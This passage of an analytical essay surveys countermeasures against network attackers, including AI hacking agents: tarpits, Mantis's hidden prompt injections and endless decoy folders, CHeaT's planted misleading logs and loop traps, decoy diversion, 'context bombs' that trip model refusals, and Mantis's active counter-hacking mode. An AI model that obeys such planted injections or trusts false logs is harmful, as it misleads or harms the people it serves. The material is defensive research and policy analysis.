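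Stalling gives less away. In the summer of 2001, a worm called Code Red was scanning the internet for web servers to infect. Liston, in *Tom Liston talks about LaBrea*, recalls wondering how to stop it and thinking of many responses, "but most of them were illegal". He settled on slowing the worm down with a *tarpit*, a program that holds connections open without doing anything useful. It works in three steps:

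1. A router asks which machine on the local network has a certain address. If nobody answers for several seconds, LaBrea assumes that the address is unused and claims it.
2. When the worm tries to connect to that address, LaBrea accepts the connection and tells the worm's computer to send data in tiny pieces.
3. LaBrea then ignores everything the computer sends. The computer keeps waiting for a reply until it gives up.

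Like a honeypot, LaBrea relies on the idea that nobody has a legitimate reason to contact an unused address. It could wrongly treat the address of a switched-off computer as unused, since that computer also fails to answer the router. But an employee who tried to reach it would only waste a few minutes.

Liston ran an early version of LaBrea on an old PC with no hard disk, covering 50 addresses. In his announcement, which Blanchard (2001) quotes on a mailing list for network operators, he reports 54 connections from the worm in ten minutes. LaBrea held each for an average of 1 minute 41 seconds, taking up about an hour and a half of the worm's scanning time in total. It held a different scanner for 24 minutes, during which the scanner sent only 170 bytes.

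Others on the list were less impressed. In a reply that Meyer (2001) quotes, Patrick Greenwell began with "Yawn" and predicted that someone would simply add a timeout. A scanner that gives up after five seconds loses only five seconds per address, although it may miss real servers that are slow to answer.

A countermeasure confined to the attacker's own connection can still raise legal concerns. According to TaoSecurity's *A Different Take on Intrusion Prevention Systems* (2004), Liston stopped offering LaBrea on his own website because he feared the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US copyright law.

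### Tarpits for AI agents

A timeout doesn't help an attacker that thinks it is making progress. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese used this weakness to build a tarpit for AI agents in *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (2024). Their program, Mantis, has an active mode that breaks into the attacker's machine and a passive mode that only wastes the attacker's time and money.

In the passive mode, Mantis runs a decoy file server that accepts anonymous logins. After an agent logs in, the server's reply includes a hidden prompt injection telling the agent that the data it needs is somewhere in the folders. Each folder the agent opens contains newly generated subfolders, with names such as "db_backups", so the search never ends. Mantis can also list thousands of folders at a time, which makes the agent's model process more text and raises the attacker's bill.

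Mantis sends the injection only after the agent has exploited a decoy, which the researchers treat as evidence of malice. This inference is reasonable when the agent has tricked a login page into letting it in without a password. An anonymous login is weaker evidence, because a curious employee might try one.

The researchers tested the passive mode on three attack agents running GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They chose three very easy practice machines as targets because an attacker who can quickly find a real weakness is harder to distract. Without Mantis, the agents succeeded in 134 of 150 runs. With the tarpit, they succeeded in five, and in 143 they were still exploring the false folders when they reached the limit of 30 rounds. The researchers saw no agent turn back once it was inside.

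*Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) takes a broader approach with CHeaT, a tool that plants misleading text in advance in places such as logs, filenames and web-page comments. One planted log entry records an update that supposedly fixed every known flaw. In another trap, three files each direct the reader to the next for a password, and the last points back to the first. PentestGPT, an attack program running GPT-4o, began to hallucinate hidden files after three trips around such a loop and hidden credentials after eight.

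They then planted ten texts on each of 11 practice machines and had PentestGPT attack every machine three times, and it never broke in. The claimed 100% success rate slightly overstates the defense's effect, because some of the machines were too hard for the agent anyway. Without the defense, it completed the initial break-in on only 14 of 33 attempts, across seven of the machines.

An attacker who knows about CHeaT can tell its agent to be suspicious. With such a warning in its instructions, the agent fell for about 1% of the traps instead of 84%, but it also rejected 94% of harmless data, so it would have missed most real opportunities. A combination of several detectors worked better overall, missing 14% of the traps and rejecting 25% of harmless data. Even at that rate, an agent that meets ten traps has a 78% chance of falling for at least one (1 − 0.858¹⁰ ≈ 0.78), if the chances are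 independent.

Much of CHeaT's text has no trigger except being read. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues require defenders to place it where it won't confuse legitimate users, but an administrator's AI assistant also reads logs and page comments. The false entry about fixed flaws could lead it to skip a necessary update.

### Diversion to an isolated copy

A decoy leaves the real server within reach, so an attacker who ignores the decoy may still succeed. Diversion avoids this by sending a suspect's later requests to a copy of the server, including any that would have worked on the real server. Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) tested diversion on AI attackers in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*.

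Before any attack, two agents running Claude Opus 4.8 prepare the defense. The first reads the web application's source code and lists up to ten places where an attack seems most likely. The second designs decoy pages, false service addresses, hints that lead to them, and decoy credentials. This preparation typically cost about $2 and took 7 to 16 minutes per application. A simple program, the *router*, then handles all the requests without consulting an AI model. It puts each client in one of three states:

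- **Normal:** The client's requests go to the real application.
- **Suspect:** The client has sent something that looks like an attack, or has received five "page not found" errors within 20 requests. Its requests still go to the real application.
- **Confirmed:** The client has used a decoy credential, opened a decoy page or false service address, or sent an attack to one of the places on the first agent's list. The router sends that request and all later ones to the copy.

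The copy has its own network, storage and false secret. The router also delays deceptive answers by two to four seconds. A client can move from normal to confirmed but never back.

The first set of tasks covered 40 critical flaws in real web applications. The attackers were Claude Opus 4.8 and ARTEX, the framework that criminals and spies had used in real intrusions, here running a DeepSeek model. They received the application's address and a list of eight kinds of damage to aim for, but no description of the flaw. ARTEX also attacked 20 applications that the researchers had not used to design the defense.

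| Attacker and tasks | Real application compromised, no defense | Real application compromised, with diversion | Valid runs with diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, 40 tasks | 26 | 5 | 40 |
| ARTEX, same 40 tasks | 20 | 0 | 31 |
| ARTEX, 20 new tasks | 15 | 0 | 20 |

Most of the nine missing ARTEX runs were invalid because the agent used a web tool, which the rules forbade. None of the recorded runs, valid or not, compromised the real application. Thirty of the valid runs were on tasks ARTEX had completed without the defense. With no successes in those 30 runs, a success rate of up to 11.6% is still statistically compatible with the results.

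ARTEX still broke into the copy on 14 of the first 40 tasks and 12 of the 20 new ones. The study doesn't show that diversion is better than refusal, because Roh and colleagues didn't test a router that returned an error to each confirmed client.

The main danger comes before confirmation, while the client can still reach the real application. The router typically confirmed ARTEX after five or six requests, which took 20 to 27 seconds. In two of the 31 valid runs on the first set, attack requests reached the real application before confirmation (seven in one run and four in the other) but did no damage. The first agent had listed the vulnerable part of the application in only 22 of 39 plans. When a plan omitted that part, the defense depended on ARTEX probing elsewhere first. An attacker who went straight to the flaw might have succeeded immediately.

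The thief's agent uses a valid key to copy ten records a second from the records server, so in 20 seconds it would copy about 200 of the organization's real records, which a later diversion could not recover.

To check for false positives, the researchers sent a harmless crawler through the application after each attack. It kept its normal status in 115 of 117 runs and became a suspect in the other two, both on an application with many broken links. The router never diverted it. The result is encouraging but limited, because the crawler only followed links. It didn't log in, search or upload anything, and it didn't copy hundreds of records in order, which the partner firm's agent does.

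A wrongly diverted employee could lose work without knowing it, because the copy has separate storage and corrections saved there would never reach the real records. Since the router can't return a diverted client to normal, Roh and colleagues advise operators to keep a way to release one.

### Context bombs

A reply can also stop an AI attacker by triggering its developer's safeguards. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues halted agents by putting a question about explosives in a login message. Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026) later applied the same idea to decoy secrets, such as false passwords. An agent that reads the secret also receives text on a forbidden topic, and its model or the company hosting the model may then refuse to continue.

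Help Net Security's *"Context bombs" can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* (2026) points out that Tracebit sells decoys, so the company has a commercial interest in the results. Its earlier tests had shown that detection alone gives defenders little time to respond. The strongest models took a critical action within an average of 14 minutes, and decoys gave defenders a head start of only about eight minutes, according to Cox's *Context bombs* (2026).

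In the new tests, five models attacked an Amazon cloud account containing about 300 resources and ten attack routes built in deliberately. Across 152 runs, agents gained full administrator access in 57% of runs without a context bomb and 5% with one. They completed at least one of the ten routes in 91% of runs without the bomb and 15% with it. Claude Opus 4.8, the most capable attacker, gained administrator access in 93% of its runs without the bomb and in none with it.

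These texts were hard to find. Tracebit reports that a phrase that stops a model in a short conversation usually fails during an attack, after the model has read tens of thousands of tokens. The company tested many candidates in a small simulated account and discarded most of them.

The text also has to match the attacker's model. Text about dangerous biology stopped Claude Opus 4.8 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, while text about political topics that are sensitive in China worked best on Chinese models accessed through Chinese providers. The trigger is still behavioral, since the agent has to read the decoy, but the agent's identity can affect the result, because two agents that do the same thing may run different models.

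A defender could plant several texts to cover more models, but this makes the defender's own agents more likely to stop too. Zeltser describes a similar problem with a decoy tool server. The defender's own agent reads the same configuration file that an attacker would, so unless someone prevents it, the agent connects to the decoy and raises an alert in every session. Tracebit suggests using texts aimed at models that the organization doesn't use, but an attacker could then avoid the effect by running the same model as the victim. This precaution also doesn't protect the security tester or the partner firm, whose agents may run any model.

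Schneier explains in *Prompt Injections for Defense* (2026) that context bombs work only against agents with built-in safeguards. He expects more attackers to run models without safeguards on their own machines. As of July, Tracebit had not tested models with their safeguards removed.

Tracebit's later study, *Making attacking agents pay* (2026), relies less on refusals. It covers 773 runs by seven models and tests nine techniques, including slow services, encrypted files that take a long time to crack, and a false security report that labels the real targets as decoys. Every run, including those without these techniques, also had ordinary decoys. The agents reached an objective in 13 of 70 runs with all nine techniques in place and in 70 of 71 without them. The study left out runs that ended in refusals, so safeguards can't explain the difference.

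Most of the remaining successes came from OpenAI's Astra, which still reached an objective in eight of ten runs, although its average run lasted 81 minutes instead of nine. Tracebit found that more capable models were generally harder to deceive. However, no agent reached an objective in the first five minutes of the 70 runs with the techniques, compared with 41 of 71 without them. The deception gave staff time to respond even when it eventually failed.

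### Shared addresses, relays and hijacked clients

For an effect to last longer than one connection, the guard must recognize the client when it reconnects. Roh and colleagues avoided this by giving each attacker a separate entrance, so their router never had to tell clients apart. On the open internet, the guard would need some way to recognize clients. As with rate limits, each option protects against some attackers and puts other people at risk.

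| What the guard recognizes | Who else may suffer the effect | How the attacker can escape |
|---|---|---|
| One connection | Other people whose requests a relay sends over it | Open another connection |
| An access key | The key's rightful owner | Use another stolen key |
| A network address | Everyone who shares the address | Move to another address |

The bystander can keep working if the guard diverts only the forger's connection, but if it diverts every request from the office's address, the bystander and all their colleagues start receiving invented records. The phrase "the attacker's own connection" can easily obscure this technical choice, which determines whether the bystander is protected.

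Some relays combine several people's requests in one connection to save time, so stalling an attacker's connection also delays everyone else using it. The Hugging Face attackers worked through another company's application, and blocking the application's address could also have cut off any legitimate users it had.

The partner firm's agent is harder to deal with because the agent itself is making the requests, but the outsider who planted its instructions may never see the replies. A context bomb about biological weapons could also cause trouble between the firm and its AI provider if the provider blamed the firm for the text.

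Deception hides the guard's suspicion from everyone it affects, so an innocent client won't know there is anything to complain about. The organization could tell the guard to refuse known partners that behave suspiciously and deceive only strangers, but that would be an identity trigger, and a thief using a partner's key would learn from the refusal that the guard had detected something.

### Search crawlers and false data

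Website owners face this problem on a large scale with AI scrapers, which copy web pages to train AI models. In March 2025, Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, reported more than 50 billion requests a day from AI crawlers. Its AI Labyrinth tool puts hidden links on a customer's pages that lead to a maze of AI-written pages. A scraper that follows them spends time on useless pages, and Cloudflare reasons that no person would go four links deep into the maze.

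A search engine's crawler might follow the links into Cloudflare's maze of false pages. The website could then disappear from search results, or the false pages could be listed there. Cloudflare therefore shows the links only to suspected scrapers and marks the maze pages so that search engines don't list them. It also exempts crawlers it has verified, an exemption triggered by identity rather than behavior. The links are tagged as not to be followed, so the maze mainly catches programs that ignore a published rule. Ignoring that rule is clearer evidence of misconduct than crawling quickly, but a new search engine with a badly written crawler could do it by accident.

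The consequences of the maze also spread beyond the crawler's connection. According to Cloudflare's *AI Labyrinth*, the company records details of trapped crawlers for use by all customers who block AI bots. A crawler that makes a mistake on one website may then be blocked from many others.

False data can spread in much the same way. In 30 of the 110 valid runs in which Roh and colleagues used deception against ARTEX, the agent reported a planted secret as genuine. In five of those reports, it correctly identified another item as a decoy. A thief who receives such a report wastes time, but a security tester may pass the false finding to the organization, which then spends money fixing a weakness that doesn't exist. False records about people can do more damage. If the guard attaches an invented criminal conviction to a real person's name, a thief who publishes the records harms someone who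 never contacted the server.

Designers can reduce this risk by choosing what the false data contains. Cloudflare fills its maze with real scientific facts unrelated to the customer's website, to avoid spreading misinformation. The guard could invent the people in its false records and keep a private list of every record it sends. If the partner firm turned out to be innocent, the organization could tell it which entries to delete.

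### Attackers who return

Countermeasures confined to the attacker's connection protect bystanders by leaving the attacker's machine alone, but this also lets the attacker come back. An attacker whose agent is caught in a tarpit can stop it, get another key and start again as a new client. If a context bomb halts the agent, the attacker can find the text that triggered the halt in the agent's log and filter it out next time.

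Each return costs the attacker money. In Tracebit's October tests, average spending on AI models per objective reached rose from $1.33 to $31.10 for the six models with complete records. That may discourage a criminal who attacks thousands of companies looking for an easy target, but it is very little for a spy agency that wants one particular set of files. Tracebit acknowledges that some attackers have plenty of time and money and can run many attempts at once.

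The attacker also remains free to go elsewhere. A server infected with Code Red might spend a minute or two stuck in Liston's tarpit, but it stayed infected and could then attack a network without one.

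## Countermeasures that reach beyond the connection

In 2001, two programmers wrote *counter-worms* against Code Red and its successor, Code Red II. A counter-worm breaks into other people's machines to remove an infection, so it changes the attacking machine itself rather than only delaying its connection.

### CRclean, Code Green and Welchia

Code Red II left a back door in the servers it infected, which let anyone with a web browser run commands on them (Weaver, Paxson and colleagues, 2003, *A Taxonomy of Computer Worms*). CRclean, written by Markus Kern, waits until Code Red II tries to infect the machine it is running on. It then breaks into the attacking machine, removes Code Red II and installs a copy of itself, which waits for the next attack. Code Green scans the internet for infected servers without waiting to be attacked, tries to patch them and closes the back doors (Smith, *New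 worms seek and destroy code red*).

Kern deliberately broke CRclean's code, and Weaver and colleagues confirm that nobody released the worm. LinuxSecurity's *Automatic Patching* reports that Code Green's author, under the name Herbert HexXer, posted its source code to a security mailing list on September 1 and disclaimed responsibility for any damage. *White Worms Don't Work* (Weaver and Ellis, 2006) lists Code Green as a counter-worm that was written and Welchia as one that was released.

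The Welchia worm appeared in August 2003, soon after the Blaster worm. It entered Windows machines through the same flaw, downloaded Microsoft's patch and removed any copy of Blaster. Bekker (2003), in *'White Hat' Worm Tries to Remove Blaster*, called it an apparently misguided attempt to do good. But because Welchia also opened a back door, Weaver and Ellis think its author patched machines to keep rival worms out.

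| Counter-worm | What sets it off | How it finds machines | Released? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRclean | An infection attempt by Code Red II | They attack it | No |
| Code Green | Signs of Code Red on a server | Scanning | Source code only |
| Welchia | An unpatched flaw, with or without Blaster | Scanning | Yes |

Only CRclean has a behavioral trigger. Welchia's is an identity trigger, since it depends on what software a machine has.

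### The damage Welchia did

Welchia looked for machines by sending pings, short messages used to check whether anything is at an address. It sent so many that it flooded local networks, and Weaver and Ellis judge it far more disruptive than Blaster. It disrupted the intranet of the US Navy and Marine Corps, and in a mailing-list message that week, Nicholas Weaver relayed a report that three-quarters of the network was unusable. According to Smarter MSP, a site for companies that manage other firms' computers, Blaster had never infected the Navy's system, and Welchia also disrupted visa processing at the State Department and forced Air Canada to check in passengers by hand.

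Several universities reported serious slowdowns, and some blocked pings altogether (Pearson, 2003, *Urgent*). At Oakland University in Michigan, which was also recovering from a power cut, Theresa Rowe wrote that the flood had "effectively stopped all traffic". Welchia even hindered the repairs it was supposed to make, according to a Symantec manager quoted in ITWeb's *Symantec security response upgrades W32.Welchia.Worm to level four threat* (2003), who said it was preventing administrators from cleaning up after Blaster.

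Welchia's author had programmed it to delete itself after January 1, 2004. Van Dussen (2004) estimated in *Nachi/Welchia Aftermath* that people had cleaned only 20–30% of the infected machines by then. Traffic returned to normal once the rest restarted and the worm deleted itself.

### What CRclean's trigger could and couldn't prevent

CRclean would probably have avoided most of this. It doesn't scan, so it would not have caused a flood of pings, and it would have left alone any network with no attacking machines. Code Red II needed a two-way connection to infect a server, so the attempt came from the machine at the other end, or from a relay. On the whole, CRclean would have responded only to hostile behavior and affected the machine responsible.

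But the machine's owner was a victim of Code Red II, and a repair can go wrong. Weaver and Ellis point out that a patch may require a restart, which could do more harm to a critical system than the infection. Suppose CRclean's repair crashed one server in a hundred. Kern might never notice the problem while cleaning ten machines, but if the worm cleaned 100,000, it would crash about a thousand. By then the copies would be running on computers he couldn't reach, so he couldn't correct them. A behavioral trigger checks whether the next machine has attacked, but it doesn't limit how many machines the effect will reach or let anyone stop it.

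Restricting a counter-worm to certain addresses may not contain it either, because many organizations use the same private address ranges for their internal networks. Weaver and Ellis describe a laptop that picks up a counter-worm in one organization and then connects to another's network, where the worm again finds permitted addresses. They also warn that false alarms could trigger a counter-worm. The best worm detectors of the time raised slightly more than one false alarm a day, a rate that is tolerable for emails to an administrator but potentially catastrophic for releasing a worm.

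A scanning counter-worm is also likely to arrive too late. Weaver and Ellis simulated a malicious worm spreading among 300,000 vulnerable machines and released an equally fast counter-worm from a single machine once 30 of them (0.01%) were infected. In the median run, the counter-worm protected less than 3% of the machines. With that head start, the malicious worm stays about 30 times as common if both multiply at the same rate, so the counter-worm reaches roughly one machine in 31 first. Even if both started at the same moment, the counter-worm would protect only half of the machines.

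Castaneda, Sezer and Xu (2004) were more hopeful. They proposed turning a captured worm into a counter-worm and reported that this worked in simulations with Code Red, Blaster and Slammer, although they acknowledged important limitations. Weaver and Ellis prefer that administrators install patching software in advance. That is safer because the owners have agreed to it, but it can't help with an attack from a stranger's unpatched computer, the situation that tempts people to write counter-worms.

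### Mantis's active mode

Mantis, the program that traps AI attackers in endless folders, also has an active mode that tries to take over the machine running the attacker's agent. Pasquini and colleagues tested this mode in 300 attacks and gained control of that machine in more than 90% of them. They used isolated practice machines and models from 2024, so the success rate against current agents could be very different.

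The counterattack worked best with the file server that accepts anonymous logins, succeeding in 148 of 150 attacks. An honest agent that logged in there would lose time in the tarpit, but the active mode would give a stranger control of its owner's computer. According to Pasquini and colleagues, the defender could then gather intelligence, seize the machine or use it to enter the attacker's network, which would extend the effect beyond the machine that had behaved badly.

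The counterattack travels in a reply, so forged requests can't redirect it to the bystander. But reaching the machine that runs the agent doesn't settle who owns it:

- **The attacker.** This is the case that supporters of counterattacks have in mind. However, Pasquini and colleagues concede that a careful attacker can keep the agent in a tightly restricted sandbox, where a counterattack may achieve little.
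- **A cloud company.** The attacker rents the machine and can quickly rent another. The company could shut it down without anyone breaking in, if the defender asked.
- **An earlier victim.** The agent may be running on a clinic's hijacked server. The clinic would then suffer two break-ins, the second by someone who meant to stop the first attacker.

During the Hugging Face intrusion, Modal's customer was in much the same position as the clinic. A defender might be able to identify the owner by searching the machine, but only after breaking into it.

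A similar question arises in the law of armed conflict when one country interferes with another's missile. Lieber Institute's *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* (2026) suggests that merely deflecting the missile may not count as an attack. But if the defender takes complete control of it and uses it to do damage, there is a strong argument that the defender has become the attacker. Mantis's tarpit resembles deflection, and its active mode is much closer to taking control.

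### The case for striking back

Supporters of striking back at attackers, which is often called *hacking back*, say the alternatives are too slow and too weak. Police seldom reach a foreign attacker during the attack, and a defender who only refuses requests leaves the attacker free to attack someone else. One target of the Chinese espionage group that Anthropic detected might have protected the others if it had been able to disable the group's machines.

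The threat of retaliation could also deter attacks, although mistakes about who is responsible weaken it.

In a 2012 online debate, Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, argued that victims should be able to follow stolen data onto the thief's machines. Orin Kerr, a law professor, replied that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act protects computers, so owning a stolen file gives the victim no authority over the computer that now holds it.

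Representative Tom Graves tried to change the law in 2017 with the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, which Congress never passed. The bill would have let victims who notified the FBI enter an attacker's computer to identify the attacker or interrupt the attack. It would not have let them destroy other people's data there, so the records server's wipe would still have been illegal. CEPA, a policy institute, supports a US program, ordered in August 2026, that requires written government approval for every operation.

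### The case against striking back

The most obvious objection is harm to bystanders, and it is unclear who would pay for it. *Partners or Provocateurs?* (Seymour and Wales, 2025) treats liability for harm to third parties as an unresolved question that policymakers should address before they let companies hack back. If the hijacked clinic lost its patient files, it could have claims against the original attacker, whom nobody can find, and against the defender, who would blame the attacker.

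A strike can also destroy evidence. If Hugging Face had erased the outside account where its attackers kept stolen credentials, OpenAI might have taken much longer to discover its role, and the agents' other victims might also have found out later.

A counterattack that crosses a border also risks escalation. It falls under the laws of the country where it lands, and Weaver and Ellis warn that a government might treat it as an act of war if it does enough damage. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* raises the same concern about AI agents that governments or their contractors send to attack real targets. If the operators lost control, the agents could hit the wrong systems, interfere with other American operations or set off a military confrontation. The article recommends testing such agents on simulated networks before using them and building in a way to shut them down.

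Breaking into someone else's computer is a serious crime in most countries, whatever the motive. In 2001 a US court sentenced Max Butler, a security consultant known as Max Vision, to 18 months in prison. His program had closed a hole in government and military servers but left a back door for him. That July, when people on a security mailing list discussed using a worm against Code Red, Michael Bragg reminded them of the case.

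Some of these objections are easier to answer than others. A government can make a counterattack legal, and a defender can copy evidence before deleting anything. The danger to bystanders is harder to remove, because the defender doesn't know whose machine is at the other end. That danger is smaller if the countermeasure does something an innocent owner would welcome.

### Removing malware under a warrant

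In January 2025 the US Justice Department announced that the FBI had deleted malware called PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States. Hackers backed by the Chinese government had used it to control infected machines and steal information. The operation worked as follows:

1. Infected computers contacted a server at a fixed internet address to ask for orders. The French security company Sekoia had gained control of that address and was working with French police.
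2. PlugX already contained a command that made it delete itself. The FBI tested the command and found that it did not affect a computer's legitimate functions or collect the contents of its files.
3. Between August 2024 and January 2025, the FBI acted under nine warrants from a federal court in Pennsylvania.
4. When an infected computer in the United States made contact, it received the command in reply.
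5. The FBI arranged for internet providers to notify the owners.

Like CRclean, the operation responded only to machines that made contact first, but unlike CRclean, it installed nothing that could spread to another computer. The command also worked only on machines running PlugX, so it would have done nothing to a healthy computer that contacted the server by mistake.

This method is far too slow for an intrusion that takes eight minutes. Sekoia had taken over the address in September 2023, nearly a year before the first warrant. The delay was acceptable because PlugX can remain on a computer for years. The command also did not remove PlugX from USB drives, through which this version spread, so a cleaned computer could be infected again.

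Deleting a file is not strictly reversible, either. Most owners would be glad to lose PlugX, but if the command had removed something they needed, the FBI could not have restored it. Quarantine, which isolates a suspicious file without erasing it, would let the owner undo a mistake and preserve the evidence.

The organization could similarly arrange in advance for its partner firm to install a switch that lets the guard pause the firm's agent for a few hours. If the agent started copying records on an outsider's instructions, the guard could stop it at the source, and the firm could restart it in the morning with its files intact. A thief would never install the switch, so the guard could still use only its replies against a thief.

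## Acting after an attack or on signs that one is coming

A guard that can pause the partner firm's agent still needs a rule for when to pause it. It could wait until the agent has copied records it had no right to see, or it could act on earlier signs. Waiting gives the guard better evidence, but by then the agent has already copied some of the records the guard was meant to protect.

### From completed harm to inferred intent

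The table follows a theft from the records server backward in time.

| Stage | What the guard observes | What it can still prevent | Innocent clients that look the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed harm | A client has copied every record and disconnected | Repeat thefts and some misuse of the copies | The security tester, at the end of a test |
| Attempt under way | A client is copying ten records a second | Loss of the remaining records | The tester, the partner firm's agent, an archivist exporting a series |
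| Preparation | A client has listed the folders and tried some locked ones | The whole theft | A new employee who is lost |
| Inferred intent | A client with a valid key connects at 3 a.m. from an unfamiliar address | The whole theft and the search before it | Anyone working late on a business trip |

All but the first row describe *anticipatory triggers*, which fire on signs of a coming attack before any hostile act is complete.

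Suppose ten thieves a year attack the server, and each goes through all four stages. In the same year, ten innocent clients copy records at high speed, 990 try a locked folder, and 9,990 connect at night from a new address. If the guard waits for rapid copying before it acts, there is a 50% chance that the client is a thief. If it acts when a client tries a locked folder, the chance is 1%, and if it acts on a night connection from a new address, 0.1%. With the costs assumed earlier for the records server, a 50% chance justifies diverting the client, a 1% chance justifies only slowing it, and a 0.1% chance justifies neither.

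A countermeasure that acts after an attack responds to something anyone can check, such as a log showing that a client copied 200 records. One that acts before an attack has to predict what the client will do from what similar clients did in the past, and deciding which clients are similar usually brings identity back in. So the earlier a countermeasure is triggered, the less accurate it is to say that it depends on behavior alone. For example, a 3 a.m. connection that would be alarming from a stranger is routine from a partner with an office in Singapore.

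Wrong predictions are also hard to discover. If the guard cuts off a client before it copies anything, the organization can't tell from the log whether the client would have copied something. The organization could have the guard record its predictions for a few months without acting on them, but during that time the guard wouldn't stop any thieves it identified.

### The Caroline formula and the Tallinn Manual

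Governments have argued for almost two centuries about how early a state may use force in self-defense. In December 1837, a militia loyal to Britain crossed from Canada into the United States and burned the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that was supplying Canadian rebels. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, later wrote that such an act was justified only if the need for self-defense was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Lawyers still use this formula to decide when a threatened attack is *imminent*, or close enough to justify force.

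The Tallinn Manual 2.0 (2017), an expert group's account of how international law applies to cyber operations, accepts that a state may act against an imminent cyber attack. Most of the experts thought Webster's standard would usually be unworkable for attacks that arrive without warning and do their damage quickly. They preferred the standard of the *last feasible window of opportunity*, under which a state may act once the attacker is clearly committed to an armed attack and the state will lose its chance to defend itself effectively if it waits.

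Australia has adopted this standard. Its attorney-general defended it as a response to modern threats in a 2017 speech quoted in *Self defence*, a guide from the NATO-accredited research center CCDCOE. France accepts self-defense against an imminent and certain attack, but not against a merely possible one. The African Union's members call the question controversial and point out that the UN Charter permits self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". Most states have taken no clear position, according to *Exploring the Necessity and Proportionality of Self-Defense in the Cyber Context* (O'Meara, 2025).

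### An attack that takes eight minutes

These tests cover armed attacks on states, and stealing records wouldn't qualify. Suppose instead that someone has planted malware in a nuclear power plant. The cooling system will fail eight minutes after they activate it. The government is considering a strike on the server that controls the malware.

If imminence depends on time, the government can't strike when it discovers the malware in March, because nothing indicates when the attack will come. O'Meara explains that planting malware lets an attacker strike later but doesn't necessarily show that an attack is imminent. If the attackers activate the malware in June, the government may strike, but it has only eight minutes, so there really is "no moment for deliberation" and no time to check whose server it is about to hit.

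If imminence depends on the defender's last opportunity to stop an attack, it also depends on how quickly the defense works. Suppose an attack does irreversible harm *T* minutes after it starts, and the defender's response takes *R* minutes to work. The defender's last chance to act comes *T* − *R* minutes after the start. If the harm occurs after eight minutes and the response takes two, the last chance comes six minutes into the attack. If the response takes an hour, the last chance comes 52 minutes before the attack begins.

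A slow defender can therefore claim a right to strike earlier, and on weaker evidence, than a fast one. The attacker must still be clearly committed to attacking, but the defender has to infer this commitment because it is a state of mind. O'Meara warns that states could abuse the right by treating the last window of opportunity as opening long before the attack.

The same arithmetic favors quick protective measures. If the plant can disconnect its cooling controls from the network within a second, it can wait for much better evidence. It also may not need to strike anyone. O'Meara holds that force is unnecessary when passive defenses would reliably stop the attack. AI intruders need only minutes, which is a good reason to automate refusals but a much weaker reason to attack an intruder's machine in advance.

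### Iran Air Flight 655

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai, 27 minutes late. The Airbus had left from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military shared with airlines. About seven minutes after takeoff, the cruiser shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard.

The aircraft had not attacked anyone. The cruiser's captain, Will Rogers, inferred it was an F-14 fighter coming to join the battle, and US rules allowed him to act on hostile intent without waiting for a hostile act. The ship's computers had recorded the radar data, so the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) could compare them with what the crew had believed.

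| | What members of the crew believed | What the data showed |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Descending, at about 7,800 feet | Climbing throughout, and at 13,500 feet when the missiles hit |
| Speed | About 450 knots | About 380 knots |
| Course | Away from the normal route and moving into an attack position | A nearly steady course inside the 20-mile-wide airway, about three miles from its center |
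| Transponder signal | A military code that Iranian F-14s used | A civilian code only |

The transponder mistake probably began when an operator's equipment kept reading signals from the airport after the airliner had left. It picked up a military code, most likely from an aircraft on the ground, and the operator attributed it to Flight 655.

The false altitude is harder to explain. A petty officer kept announcing that the aircraft was descending, although the display at his station would have shown it climbing. The inquiry suggested that stress had led him to fit the data to the attack he expected, which its medical advisers called "scenario fulfillment". He might also have read out the falling range as the altitude. The captain's air-defense adviser passed the reports on without checking his own screen. Several of the crew later remembered seeing an altitude of 7,800 feet, but the airliner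 passed through that altitude about half a minute after the missiles hit, as it fell toward the sea.

Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, a US Navy history, gives another explanation. The computer had changed the airliner's track number and reassigned the old number to a US Navy jet, which was descending toward an aircraft carrier far away. When Rogers asked about the old number, he received an accurate report on the jet instead of the airliner. The inquiry's timeline lists that track at 448 knots, close to the speed the crew reported for the airliner, but the inquiry ruled out a mix-up in the data link between ships.

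Rogers first planned to fire when the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away but held back, partly because it was not emitting the radar signals he expected from a fighter. The missiles left the ship when the aircraft was ten miles away, the distance inside which he believed his defenses would become less effective. The altitude reports he received were accurate until the aircraft was about 15 miles away, but the false ones came in the last half minute, so waiting gave him worse evidence.

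The inquiry concluded that Rogers had acted prudently, given the information he had and the time available, which was less than four minutes. It found no negligence by US personnel and held that Iran shared responsibility for letting an airliner fly near a battle. It acknowledged that if Rogers had relied only on his computer system's data, he might not have fired.

Two senior officers who endorsed the report disagreed about how much the errors mattered. General George Crist thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely that either the altitude or the F-14 identification had decided the outcome. The aircraft had taken off from a military airfield, was heading straight for a ship in combat, and had not answered radio warnings. These observations were correct, but they were also consistent with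 a scheduled flight whose route passed over the battle.

Under local orders, ships labeled every aircraft from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", which is an identity trigger. Crist directed that the guidance be corrected. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*, Crowe told reporters that Rogers never received the clear evidence he thought he needed that the aircraft had *not* come to join the fight. An airliner can hardly supply such evidence if it doesn't know it is under suspicion. If Crowe was right, better data might not have saved the airliner, because the crew had presumed it hostile from the start.

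A nearby frigate, the USS *Sides*, was tracking the same aircraft. Cox recounts that its captain, David Carlson, aimed his missile radar at the aircraft to provoke a reaction, since a fighter would probably carry equipment to detect the beam. Because the aircraft didn't react, was climbing gradually and emitted no signals typical of an F-14, Carlson decided that it was an airliner. Rogers, by contrast, had treated the lack of an answer to his radio warnings as a sign of hostility. Carlson didn't pass on his conclusion because he assumed that the *Vincennes*'s crew had better information.

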